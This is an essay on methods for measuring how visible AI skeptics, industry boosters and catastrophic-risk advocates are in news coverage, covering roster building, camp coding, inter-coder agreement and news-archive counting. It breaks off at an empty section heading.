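# Measuring the Public Visibility of AI Skeptics, Industry Promoters and Catastrophic-Risk Advocates

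## The three camps and what it means to be visible

Artificial intelligence (AI) became everyday news after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and a public argument about it followed. Three groups do much of the arguing. Capability skeptics say publicly that AI systems can do less now, or will be able to do less soon, than people commonly claim. Boosters promote AI's benefits and its rapid development, often with a commercial stake in it. Catastrophic-risk advocates warn that advanced AI could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Part of the argument is about which group gets too much attention. Counts of news mentions, web searches, followers or speaking invitations can help settle that if researchers first decide who belongs to which group and what counts as attention.

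### Who is in each camp

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, is among the best-known capability skeptics. He criticizes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and especially the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) repeated his warnings that these models are unreliable and that the companies selling them struggle to make a profit, but admitted that the industry's high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects to the field's name. In her view, "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) traced the term to a 1950s grant proposal, where it already served as marketing. Ed Zitron, a journalist, calls the AI boom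 a bubble and argues mostly from company finances.

Marc Andreessen of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz is probably the purest example of a booster. He said on Joe Rogan's podcast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level ability across most tasks, had arrived about three months earlier (Hale, 2026, *We crossed that about 3 months ago*). Other boosters include David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, and Jensen Huang, who ran the chipmaker Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026.

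Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. Nate Soares co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kaste (2025) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that people in this camp think the machine-learning methods behind today's models have made it harder to work out how to keep a system smarter than humans in line with human interests. Geoffrey Hinton, a former Google researcher who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, gave the warning scientific weight in 2023. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, issues similar warnings while building the technology, so he is one of several people who fit two camps.

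### Why a single line fails

Journalists often arrange these people on one line, with optimists at one end and pessimists at the other. *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a who's who from the news agency AFP run by the South African broadcaster eNCA, places warning voices such as Hinton and Yudkowsky on one side, Andreessen, Sacks and Huang on the other, and large technology companies in a cautious middle. It omits Marcus, Bender and Zitron, and a count based on its list would show no visibility for capability skeptics simply because of that omission.

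The trouble is that the camps disagree about several things at once, and they line up differently on each.

| | AI is, or soon will be, very powerful | AI companies deserve strong criticism | Extinction is a serious prospect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability skeptics | No | Yes | Mostly no, or not soon |
| Boosters | Yes | No | No |
| Catastrophic-risk advocates | Yes | Usually yes | Yes |

Each column separates a different camp from the other two. Andreessen and Yudkowsky can agree that machines are reaching or passing human ability but draw opposite conclusions about whether to hurry. Yudkowsky and Zitron both attack the AI companies, Yudkowsky because their products may become too powerful and Zitron because he thinks customers will never pay enough for them. The third pairing appeared at a 2023 Munk Debate on whether AI poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer with high hopes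 for the technology, argued the "no" side with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who doubted that AI could become that dangerous in the near term.

LeCun's place on the line hides his low opinion of LLMs. AFP puts him in the go-faster camp because he dismisses the danger of extinction, but he has also said that LLMs "suck", a remark that Marcus likes to point out.

The distinction between skeptics and catastrophic-risk advocates matters for measurement. Suppose someone runs a few thousand articles through software that scores each as positive or negative about AI. An article quoting Soares on extinction and an article quoting Marcus on unreliable chatbots would both score as negative. The total would measure something like unease about AI, but it would not show whether readers had encountered the claim that AI is too strong or the claim that it is too weak.

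The division into three camps is a simplification, and other writers divide the debate differently. Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, distinguish "doomsayers", "reformers" concerned with present harms such as biased policing and badly paid data work, and "warriors" who speak of national security and competition with China. Michel Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* maps an AI safety tribe, an ethics-and-bias tribe, a group of accelerationists and two rival factions around the Trump White House. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies. The division into skeptics, boosters and risk advocates suits the specific question of what the public hears about how powerful AI is and what should follow from that. Its drawback is that people who object to AI over bias, labor or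 copyright have no camp unless they also dispute what the systems can do.

### The 2024 dispute over what skeptics believe

In December 2024, Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, was struck by the gap between two groups of AI critics after attending a conference in Berkeley. "External" critics post on social networks and in newsletters, while "internal" critics build or study AI for a living. By his account in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* (2024), the external critics believe that AI is "fake and sucks", and the internal critics believe that it is "real and dangerous". Newton sided with the second view.

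His case for "real" rested on use and money. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users at the time, technology companies planned to spend about $250 billion on infrastructure the following year, and he had a growing file of practical applications, from detecting tuberculosis by voice to catching scams. As he reconstructed it, the opposing argument is that LLMs only predict text and do not understand concepts as people do, so they cannot become superintelligent; that making them larger brings diminishing gains; that these limits are permanent; and that investors will therefore never recover their money. He associated the conclusion with Marcus above all, but conceded that Marcus does not exactly say that AI is fake and sucks.

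Marcus replied almost immediately in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, where he called the split a false dichotomy because an overrated system can still do damage. A program that can't recognize facts, he argued, is still good at producing propaganda. He said he expects AGI, though not soon and not from LLMs alone, and called for a global treaty to prepare for it.

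The fullest reply came from Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education and counts himself a skeptic. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, Riley (2024) sorted the field into eight groups and gave Marcus his own heading because he fits several of them. The groups include cognitive scientists who doubt that LLMs can reason, scholars of language, defenders of human art, teachers, the researchers around Timnit Gebru's institute DAIR, and programmers who enjoy finding out where the models break. Riley asked whether the members of each group think AI is fake or that it sucks. He answered no for seven groups and "kind of" only for what he called the neo-Luddite wing, which includes Zitron. Willison (2024), a programmer whom Riley listed among the technical skeptics, wrote that the description sounded right to him. The political scientist Dave Karpf took another position in *Weighing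 in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, that AI is real and the hype around it is manufactured.

Riley argued better than Newton about who the skeptics are. He named people and stated their views, while Newton's label fit few of them and, as Newton admitted, did not quite fit the man he discussed most. But Newton's strongest point still stands. He complained that skeptics focus on what current systems get wrong while developers keep improving them, and he noted that GPT-4 could answer the prompts Marcus had used to expose errors in earlier models. Marcus replied that developers train new models on published examples, and that the general kinds of error remain. Counting mentions cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about AI itself.

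Riley reports that when he pressed Newton to name skeptics other than Marcus, Newton offered only Zitron and the blog Pivot to AI. Marcus listed fifteen others whom Newton had left out. Newton, an informed journalist, had judged the whole field by a few highly visible people. Riley's account also implies that "AI skeptic" is ordinarily a broader term than "capability skeptic". A teacher who worries that chatbots work all too well as a way to avoid thinking belongs to Riley's movement but does not claim that AI is weak.

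### Visibility, influence and being right

Visibility is how often a person or argument is put before an audience, whatever the audience makes of it. Influence is a change in what people believe or do that would not have happened without that person or argument. The everyday word "prominent" does not distinguish between the two. Newton's essay made Marcus more visible by mentioning him many times, but its purpose was to persuade readers that he was wrong.

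Visibility also does not track accuracy. The programmer Dan Luu reviewed Zitron's past forecasts because Zitron was the most widely cited AI skeptic he had seen. One of the claims Luu examined in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* was Zitron's November 2024 description of Meta as a dying company. Meta's revenue grew by 22 percent in 2025 and was 30 percent higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but people kept citing Zitron.

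Public relations practice divides visibility by how a person comes by it:

- **Earned visibility** is attention that others give, such as a news interview or an invitation to speak. Andreessen's appearance on Rogan's podcast is an example, and so is the news article about it, which means that a single remark can enter a count twice.
- **Owned visibility** comes through a person's own channels. Zitron's paid newsletter costs $70 a year and usually runs to between 10,000 and 18,000 words a week, according to the notice at the top of *The AI Hater's Manifesto* (2026). No editor has to agree that he is worth hearing.
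- **Paid visibility** is attention that someone buys, mainly through advertising. Political money needs some care here. Andreessen and his allies fund political action committees, which AFP's writers describe as donating to lawmakers who promote AI growth. A donation puts no argument before the public, though an advertisement bought with the same money would.

A large newsletter audience shows that a writer has loyal readers, and many news quotations show that editors take a writer seriously, but neither establishes the other. Earned attention does not require a well-funded campaign. In 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton published an essay treating AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. Justen observed that the essay became a standard reference point even though nobody was spending millions to promote the idea.

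### Stocks, flows and denominators

Some measures of visibility are stocks, which are quantities at one moment, such as the number of followers an account has today. Others are flows, which build up over a period, such as mentions this month. Stocks favor people who started early, since followers accumulate and seldom leave, even when they have stopped reading. Flows rise and fall with events. On November 12, 2026, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as chief executive, and any count of his mentions for that month will include coverage of the resignation, much of which contains no argument about AI. That evening Marcus warned on the business channel CNBC that Nvidia's troubles could bring down the companies that relied on its financing, so the same event led to mentions of both a booster and a skeptic within hours. The change in a stock between two dates is a flow, and it is often more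 informative than the total. Adding a stock to a flow makes no sense, but a gain of 5,000 followers in a month can be compared with that month's mentions.

Raw totals need a denominator, the quantity by which one divides to make them comparable. The commonest result is share of voice:

share of voice = (mentions of one camp ÷ mentions of everyone on the list) × 100

Suppose skeptics' mentions rise from 200 a month to 300 while mentions of everyone on the list rise from 1,000 to 2,000. Skeptics' mentions have grown by 50 percent, but their share of voice has fallen from 20 percent to 15, and a press release could truthfully report either change. Dividing mentions by the number of people counted shows whether a camp depends on one or two prominent people. Dividing by all articles about AI shows whether the camps feature much in the coverage at all, because a camp could hold 60 percent of the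 share of voice and still appear in only one AI article in fifty.

Without a denominator, claims about who dominates rest on impressions. In 2023 Schneier and Sanders called the doomsayers' perspective the loudest, and Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023) judged that people trying to ward off doomsday commanded the public narrative. By 2026 AFP was placing Garry Tan, a booster who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, among the loudest voices against regulation. These judgments may all have been right when they were made, but none included a count.

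### Who compares, and in what order

Media researchers compare visibility to learn whose views reach the public. Campaigners do it to show that their side is going unheard, or that their opponents are heard everywhere. Funders want to know whether their grants have gained anyone public attention, and public relations firms report share of voice to clients to show that their fee was worth paying. Most of these people would prefer a particular result, and they usually also choose whom to count. Even a guide to the camps can have a funder with an interest in the debate. Justen first gave his guide as a talk to incoming AI journalists, and he disclosed that his employer, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, receives money from Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work.

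A careful comparison goes in this order:

1. **Roster.** Draw up the list of people to count and assign each to a camp, before looking at any figures. Changing the list afterwards makes it easy to produce whichever winner one likes.
2. **Measures.** Choose several, covering both earned and owned visibility, and fix the period and the denominator for each.
3. **Money.** Find out who pays for each person's work and publicity, so as to separate attention that others gave freely from attention that someone bought.
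4. **Interpretation.** Decide what the numbers support. A high share of voice is good evidence that a camp often gets in front of an audience. To call the camp influential takes evidence that beliefs or decisions changed, and that they would not have changed anyway.

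## Choosing whom to count and assigning them to camps

The results of a count depend heavily on who is on the roster, as a study of AI's reputation shows. CARMA, a company that monitors news coverage for corporate clients, evaluated 12,000 articles from 2025, drawn from 500 leading news outlets in 37 markets. The study, *Hype, hope or harm?*, ranked AI leaders by their share of media attention. Sam Altman of OpenAI had 33 percent, Elon Musk of xAI 27, Huang 13, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta 9, Satya Nadella of Microsoft 5 and Amodei 4, according to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026).

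CARMA did not sort these people into camps, but readers may do so to find out whether boosters dominate the news. All six ran companies that sell AI or the chips for it, so coding them all as boosters is defensible. Boosters then get 91 percent of the attention and catastrophic-risk advocates get none. But Musk and Amodei both warn of catastrophe, and moving them to the risk camp changes the split for the same articles to 60 percent for boosters and 31 percent for risk advocates.

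### Could a skeptic have appeared in the ranking?

Capability skeptics score zero under both codings. Unless they could have scored above zero, this result doesn't show that the press ignored them.

The six leaders account for 91 percent, which leaves 9 percent for people whom CARMA's article does not name. Marketing-Interactive's *Media optimism anchors global AI narrative despite gap in public trust* lists the main groups of commentators in the coverage as chief executives (43 percent), academics (26 percent) and regulators (20 percent). This doesn't prove that academics were excluded from the ranking, since many academics with a few mentions each could make up the 26 percent without any of them having as many as Amodei.

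The next edition, *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), covered 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026 and ranked ten "leading voices", all of them chief executives: Musk 30 percent, Altman 28, Amodei 17, Huang 10, Zuckerberg 4, Nadella 3, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind 3, Andy Jassy of Amazon 2, Tim Cook of Apple 2 and Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral 1. These shares add up to exactly 100, so they were calculated among the ten chief executives alone, although academics made up 14 percent of the commentators in the same coverage. An open ranking, cut off after tenth place and with its shares recalculated, could produce the same chart only if everyone else attracted less coverage than Mensch, including Pope Leo XIV, whose warnings about AI Sanchis describes as high-profile.

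The ranking almost certainly covered only company heads, and the unexplained 9 percent in the 2025 study probably went to other executives. Marcus could have appeared in all 12,000 articles and still scored zero. CARMA's figures are good evidence of how attention divides among company heads, but they don't measure attention to skeptics.

### Ways to build a roster

Most comparisons start from names the researcher already knows. This is quick and lets the researcher include every camp, but it selects people who are already visible in what the researcher reads. Newton's short list of skeptics had this fault.

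Using a published list avoids the suspicion of hand-picking, but the sample then reflects the purposes of whoever made the list. To compare the views of influential people with the public's, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) considered three lists in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*: TIME magazine's 100 most influential people in AI, a United Nations advisory body with 39 members, and a working party of 14 at the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. People from industry made up 31 percent of TIME's list, 22 percent of the OECD group and 7 percent of the UN body. Government officials made up 71 percent of the OECD group, while academics were the largest group on the UN body. Only five people were on both the TIME and UN lists. A study will find industry prominent or nearly absent depending on which list it uses. Moreira and colleagues chose TIME's because it covered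 the widest range of sectors and ages. Its editors had finished it in August 2023, so it omits anyone who became well known later.

Other lists use categories that don't match the camps. Everything-PR's *The AI Communications 100* (2026) ranks people by their supposed influence on what chatbots answer, and its top ten are all company executives. Its "Critics & Theorists" category includes Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who warn of catastrophe, but also Marcus, Gebru and Bender, as well as Ethan Mollick, a business professor who teaches executives how to use AI. LeCun is in a different category, for open-source AI, and Yudkowsky, Soares and Zitron are not on the list. The site's editors choose the names, and the site has the same owners as a public relations firm. Lists like this also change, so anyone who borrows one should keep a dated copy. Everything-PR's June 2026 announcement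 mentioned the journalist Kara Swisher and the communications executive Hannah Wong, but the November version includes neither, and its summary of that month's changes doesn't mention them.

Choosing people by citation count looks more objective. A researcher can take the most-cited scientists and look for them in the news, as the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* did with 150 academics. But this method excludes people without an academic record, including Zitron and most boosters, and favors older researchers, whose papers have had longer to collect citations.

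Another approach starts from a few known accounts on a social network, adds the accounts they follow, and repeats the step. One leaderboard of AI accounts works this way. The method finds people magazine editors have never heard of, but it also reproduces the social circle of the starting accounts and misses anyone who has left the platform.

A study can also count everyone named in its articles instead of starting from a fixed list. *Dream machine* (2026), a study of AI and creative work, ranked everyone whose name appeared in at least three of its articles. Altman came first with 32 articles, and Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated actress, came second with 30. Taylor Swift, James Cameron and Paul McCartney were all in the top eight, while Hassabis appeared in four articles. An open count reflects the subject of the articles, and most of the people in this one have no known position on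 how powerful AI is or will be. Still, an open count is the best check on a fixed list. A count of a few hundred articles would show which frequently quoted people the list had missed, and would quickly have shown that CARMA's ranking left out academics and regulators.

### Famous names, matched roles and wider samples

A common shortcut is to compare the most famous member of each camp, such as Altman, Marcus and Yudkowsky. But fame is more or less what the study is supposed to measure, so this method selects people by the outcome. Suppose one camp has one member with 300 mentions and nine with 10 each, while another has ten members with 60 each. Comparing only the most famous members puts the first camp ahead by 300 to 60, even though it has fewer mentions in total, 390 to 600.

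Altman's job also causes a problem, because he gets into the news when OpenAI raises money, releases a product or goes to court, and many of those articles have nothing to do with his opinions about AI's future. Comparing him with Marcus means comparing the head of a large company with a retired professor. Matching professors with professors, company heads with company heads, and authors with authors reduces this problem. Marcus's book *Taming Silicon Valley* came out in 2024 and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, so a fair comparison of the two would cover the six months after each was published rather than a single calendar year.

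Matching speakers by role has a drawback, because role and camp are correlated. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, described company leaders who said that superhuman AI was close and many researchers who doubted it. Hardly any capability skeptics run large AI companies. A matched comparison can show whether editors prefer one view when the speakers have similar standing, but it removes the effect of one of the main reasons boosters are so visible. Someone who wants to know how often the public hears each view needs the unmatched total.

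Larger groups make the result less dependent on any one person. In the best-known precedent, from climate science, Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019) compared 386 prominent contrarians, who dispute mainstream climate science, with 386 expert scientists across about 100,000 news articles in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility*. Contrarians featured in 49 percent more articles than scientists, but only 1 percent more in mainstream outlets. The two groups were equal in size but not comparable, because one consisted of prominent people and the other of experts, and prominent people are likely to appear in more articles whatever they believe. The researchers later published an *Addendum* (2020) to clarify the choices and assumptions behind the two lists.

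For AI, a researcher could list a few hundred people from sources outside the news, such as conference programs, signatures on open letters and the staff pages of companies and think tanks. The researcher could then draw a random sample within each role and assign people to camps afterwards. If the list came from news articles, the sample would include only people who had already received news coverage.

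### The hard cases

Andreessen and Yudkowsky are easy to assign to a camp, but several of the people who get the most attention are difficult to place. It helps to ask separately, yes or no, whether a person meets each camp's definition, so that one person can belong to more than one camp. Views on regulation and on the AI companies belong in separate columns.

In April 2026 Amodei repeated his warning that AI could cause a "serious employment crisis". Anthropic had just announced a model so powerful that it gave access to only a few partners. Altman called this "fear-based marketing", as reported in Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). Coders don't have to decide whether Altman was right, because visibility depends on what Amodei says publicly, whatever his motives. The jobs warning alone would not put him in the risk camp, because unemployment is not a catastrophe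 in the sense used here. He belongs in that camp because he also warns of catastrophe, which Sanchis lists among the themes of his coverage in 2026.

Musk said in February 2025 that AI was turning out to be an existential risk and put the chance of human "annihilation" at 20 percent, according to TIME's *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*. He was running an AI company at the time, so he is both an industry promoter and a risk advocate, like Amodei.

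LeCun fits two other camps. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) analyzes an interview in which he argued that people overstate the catastrophic risks and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. That argument and his general enthusiasm for AI make him a booster. He is also a capability skeptic because of his low opinion of LLMs, and he now has a financial interest in their falling short. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to found AMI Labs, which builds "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves.

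Marcus seems hard to assign to a camp only if the coder treats support for regulation as a sign of belief in catastrophe. Some people who expect extinction also want a global treaty, but Marcus's main public claim is still that AI is overrated.

Gebru and Bender are harder to classify, because much of what they say concerns harm that AI already does, and a person can criticize biased software without thinking it weak. They don't belong with the risk advocates, because they side with a common objection to that camp, that talk of extinction distracts from the real harms of today's AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs this objection and replies that many risk advocates worry about both. Bender is a fairly clear skeptic, since she objects even to the term "artificial intelligence". Gebru's statements about hype count as skepticism too, but her work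 on discrimination needs a separate category, because including it would overstate how visible skeptics are.

| | Says AI is overrated | Promotes rapid development | Warns of catastrophe | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | No | Yes, by building it | Yes | Booster and risk advocate |
| Musk | No | Yes, by building it | Yes | Booster and risk advocate |
| LeCun | Yes, about LLMs | Yes, for other methods | No | Booster and skeptic |
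| Marcus | Yes | No | Not his main claim | Skeptic |
| Bender | Yes | No | No | Skeptic |
| Gebru | Yes, about hype | No | No | Skeptic, with a separate code for present harms |

Researchers then have to decide how to count people who belong to two camps. Splitting each of their mentions equally between the camps would turn CARMA's 2025 result into 75.5 percent for boosters and 15.5 percent for risk advocates. Those figures are more precise than the evidence allows, because nobody knows whether Musk's coverage splits evenly. It is more honest to publish the range, which runs from 91 percent for boosters and 0 for risk advocates, if all of Musk's mentions count for the boosters, to 60 and 31 percent, if they all count for the risk advocates.

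### Coding people or coding statements

When a person is assigned to a camp, all of that person's coverage counts toward it, whatever the topic. Amodei's share in CARMA's rankings rose from 4 percent in 2025 to 17 percent in the first half of 2026, and Sanchis attributes the rise to Anthropic's clashes with the US government over export controls and military AI. An article about those clashes may not mention extinction. Similarly, Musk was in the news partly because xAI merged with SpaceX and regulators were looking into xAI's chatbot, Grok.

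Researchers can code each statement instead of assigning each speaker to a camp. Koçak and colleagues used several LLMs together to extract 1,943 conclusions, and the reasoning behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Two human coders checked the output for a sample of thirty speakers. The software labeled each conclusion optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. On existential risk, 87 conclusions were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. On employment, optimistic conclusions outnumbered pessimistic ones 66 to 36. One label per guest would have hidden this difference between topics. Some guests also drew both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on the same topic. When the researchers paired opposing conclusions on existential risk, they discarded 40 pairs in which both came from the same speaker.

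Speakers can also make statements that don't match their camp. At a 2025 prize ceremony, LeCun, Hinton, Bengio and Huang sat on a panel with two other leading figures. The Decoder reported that the panelists agreed progress would not be immediate and many of the hardest problems remained unsolved. A researcher counting people would record an appearance for every camp, while one counting statements would record boosters and risk advocates making a mildly skeptical point.

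Coding statements is slower than coding people and requires the full text. An article that only mentions someone has no statement to code. A workable compromise is to code people for the whole collection, then read a random sample of a few hundred mentions to see what they contain. If one in ten of Musk's mentions included a warning of catastrophe, his 27 percent in CARMA's ranking would contribute 2.7 points to the visibility of that warning.

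### Why assignments need dates

In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May 2023 he, Hassabis and Amodei signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. TIME recounts both statements. By March 2025 Barfield was quoting Altman as a leading voice for the view that AGI was "coming into view", and a year later Altman complained about Amodei's fear-based marketing. If one statement is enough to assign someone to a camp and old statements still count, Altman and Hassabis are risk advocates, and the result changes again.

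| Rule | 2025: boosters–risk advocates | First half of 2026: boosters–risk advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Every company head is a booster | 91–0 | 100–0 |
| Musk and Amodei are risk advocates | 60–31 | 53–47 |
| Altman and Hassabis are too, because of the 2023 statement | 27–64 | 22–78 |

The last rule changes the winner, even though all three rules are based on things these people said or did. Hassabis is not among the six leaders in the 2025 figures, so only Altman changes camp in that column. The last rule is the worst of the three, because it uses a statement Altman signed in 2023 to classify what he was telling the public in 2026. A better rule would require a statement from the two years before the end of the period. For 2025 that window opens in January 2024, so it excludes the joint statement and includes Musk's 20 percent. For each person, the roster should list the statement, its date,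 where it appeared and the person's job during the period, since LeCun spent 2025 at Meta and 2026 at his own company.

### Checking that coders agree

Two people should assign the camps separately, without seeing any visibility figures. The percentage of names on which they agree will flatter them, because they would agree on some names by luck. The best-known measure that corrects for this is Cohen's kappa, which *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes as the share of agreement that remains after removing chance:

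κ = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of people on whom the coders agreed, and Pe is the share on whom they would agree by chance. Suppose the first coder labels 50 of 100 people as boosters, 30 as risk advocates and 20 as skeptics, and the second coder labels 60, 20 and 20. If they had assigned these labels at random, they would on average both have chosen "booster" for 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent of the people, "risk advocate" for 6 percent and "skeptic" for 4 percent, so Pe is 40 percent. If they actually agreed on 80 people, kappa is (0.80 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 0.67.

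A kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 is conventionally called "substantial" agreement, though *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses these bands, describes them as arbitrary. Kappa also depends on how common each category is, as *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells* notes about the grading of tumor images. If both coders call 90 of the 100 people boosters and put five in each of the other camps, chance alone produces about 81.5 percent agreement. The same 80 percent agreement then gives a kappa of −0.08, slightly worse than chance. Coders who can't tell a skeptic from a risk advocate can therefore show high raw agreement on a roster full of executives. The ordinary formula also assumes one camp per person. For people like Musk and LeCun, coders need a version that allows several categories, such as the one in *Measuring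 agreement among several raters*.

Kappa gives everyone on the roster equal weight, but a few people get most of the attention. Two coders could agree on 99 of 100 names and disagree only on Musk, who received 27 percent of the attention in CARMA's 2025 ranking. Researchers should therefore publish the names the coders disagreed on, along with the result under each coding.

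## Counting who is named and quoted in the news

A researcher who has a roster can search a news database for each name and record the totals. Every stage of this work involves a choice, and some of these choices can change which camp appears most visible.

### What each archive leaves out

LexisNexis is a subscription database with the full text of newspapers, magazines and some broadcasts. Academics like it because they can read every article they count, but it holds only what publishers have licensed to it. *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?* (Lüders, Promies and colleagues, 2026) used LexisNexis to study German coverage of ChatGPT and similar tools, so it could not include the Süddeutsche Zeitung or the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, two of the country's most influential dailies.

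Media Cloud is a free research platform that gathers stories from news websites. It is good for following a topic over time, but for copyright reasons it gives researchers counts and links instead of the articles. When researchers fetch the pages from those links later, some are unavailable. *Dream machine* got readable text from 1,438 of the 1,574 web addresses it tried. The rest had disappeared or blocked automated visitors.

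GDELT, also free, monitors online news around the world and publishes a machine-made list of the people named in each article, but these lists miss some people. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (Hoxha and Qirici, 2026) compared GDELT's names with those a language model found in the same Albanian articles from April 2026. GDELT listed 799 names and the model listed 1,860, with only about 560 on both lists. Nobody checked the names by hand, so some of the model's extra names may be mistakes, and the software probably works better in English than in Albanian. Even so, anyone using GDELT's person counts should first read a sample of articles to see whom it missed.

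Television transcripts usually identify each speaker, but they cover national news and talk programs much better than local stations. Closed captions, the text broadcasters provide for deaf viewers, cover more programs but often mark only that the speaker has changed.

The mix of outlets in an archive also affects the count. Tsimpoukis, in *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground*, collected 13,795 articles from nine French newspapers. Half came from two business dailies, Les Échos and La Tribune, and 268 came from the communist daily L'Humanité. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) uses a collection of articles about AI's negative impacts. Forbes, Fortune and Business Insider account for 24 percent of its 7,983 American articles, and the New York Times for less than 5 percent. Reporters at business publications interview mostly business people, so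 a pooled count from either collection would favor boosters. Calculating each camp's share within each outlet, then averaging across outlets, keeps the most prolific ones from dominating the result.

### Finding the right articles and the right people

A search needs one query for articles about AI and another for each person. Tsimpoukis searched for "intelligence artificielle" and "deep learning" but left out IA, the French abbreviation, because it would have brought in irrelevant articles. The query missed some specialized coverage, such as articles that mention only machine learning.

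Two numbers describe how well a query works. Precision is the share of the retrieved articles that belong in the study. Recall is the share of all the articles that belong in the study that the query manages to retrieve. The F-score combines them:

F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Lüders and colleagues compared 20 versions of their query and chose one with a recall of 1 and an F-score of 0.78. Those figures imply a precision of about 0.64, so more than a third of the articles it returned were off topic, and the researchers removed them by hand. They had already excluded "Textil" from the query, because a search for words beginning with "text" also finds articles about textiles. Favoring recall over precision is the right choice for a small study, because researchers can discard irrelevant articles but won't see relevant ones that the query missed.

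Names cause similar trouble. Mistral's chief executive is Arthur Mensch, and "Mensch" is the German word for a human being, so a search for his surname in German newspapers would make him the most famous man in the country. French papers often write LeCun as "Le Cun". Other people are called Gary Marcus, and Marcus is also a common first name. The usual solution is to search for the full name, including its variant spellings, together with a word such as "AI" or the person's employer, and then to read perhaps a hundred of the results for each person. The sample gives a correction:

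corrected count = raw count × precision ÷ recall

Suppose a search for a skeptic returns 500 articles, 80 percent of them about the right person, while a search for a risk advocate with a rarer name returns 400, all about the right person. If both searches miss the same share of relevant articles, the two people are equally covered, with 400 correct articles each, and the skeptic's extra 100 results are about other people with the same name.

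### Copies of the same story

News agencies sell their stories to hundreds of outlets, and an archive may hold dozens of copies of one article. Say a skeptic appears in 30 separately written articles and a booster appears in 10, one of which is an agency story that 60 websites ran. If each article counts once, however many copies there are, the skeptic has 75 percent of the appearances. If every copy counts, the booster has 69 appearances and the skeptic's share drops to 30 percent.

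Either total can be right, depending on the question. The agency story should count once in a study of whom reporters choose to speak to, because only one reporter made that choice. If the study measures how often the argument came before readers, it should include the copies, preferably weighted by audience. Researchers should not simply accept the number of copies in the database, because archives differ in how many they keep.

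Software finds copies by cutting each article into overlapping runs of a few words and comparing the runs:

similarity = runs that appear in both articles ÷ distinct runs that appear in either

A researcher might treat two articles with a similarity above 0.8 as copies. But editors often shorten agency stories from the bottom, so some copies fall below that threshold and may leave out a skeptic quoted in the last paragraph of the original. Regional newspapers need a separate check. The German sample included the Rheinische Post and three of its local editions, which can carry the same article under different titles.

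### Articles, mentions and quotations

Next the researcher has to decide what to count. Imagine three articles:

- A report on a product launch names a booster nine times and quotes him four times.
- An interview names a skeptic six times and quotes her six times, and mentions the booster once.
- A roundup names the booster twice and quotes him once. It names and quotes the skeptic and a risk advocate once each.

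| What the researcher counts | Booster | Skeptic | Risk advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles that name the person | 3 (50%) | 2 (33%) | 1 (17%) |
| Mentions of the name | 12 (60%) | 7 (35%) | 1 (5%) |
| Articles that quote the person | 2 (40%) | 2 (40%) | 1 (20%) |
| Quotations | 5 (38%) | 7 (54%) | 1 (8%) |

The booster has by far the most mentions, is quoted in as many articles as the skeptic, and has fewer quotations than she does. A long article about one person can add many mentions to that person's total, while an article count gives a profile and a passing reference equal weight. Counting quotations comes closest to measuring whether readers encountered a person's argument, but it takes the most work. For most comparisons of the camps, the best single unit is the number of articles that quote or paraphrase a person, reported alongside the number that merely name them.

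Published figures are sometimes repeated with different units. In 2018 the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at Oxford, examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Its press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, put the share of *articles* based on industry sources at 33 percent. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen, one of the researchers, later described the same 33 percent as a share of the individual *sources* in the coverage. These claims differ because an article can have several sources. Nielsen's version is more likely to be correct, since Brennen and Nielsen's summary, *An Industry-Led Debate*, also refers to a plurality of sources (the largest group, but less than half).

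### Deciding who said what

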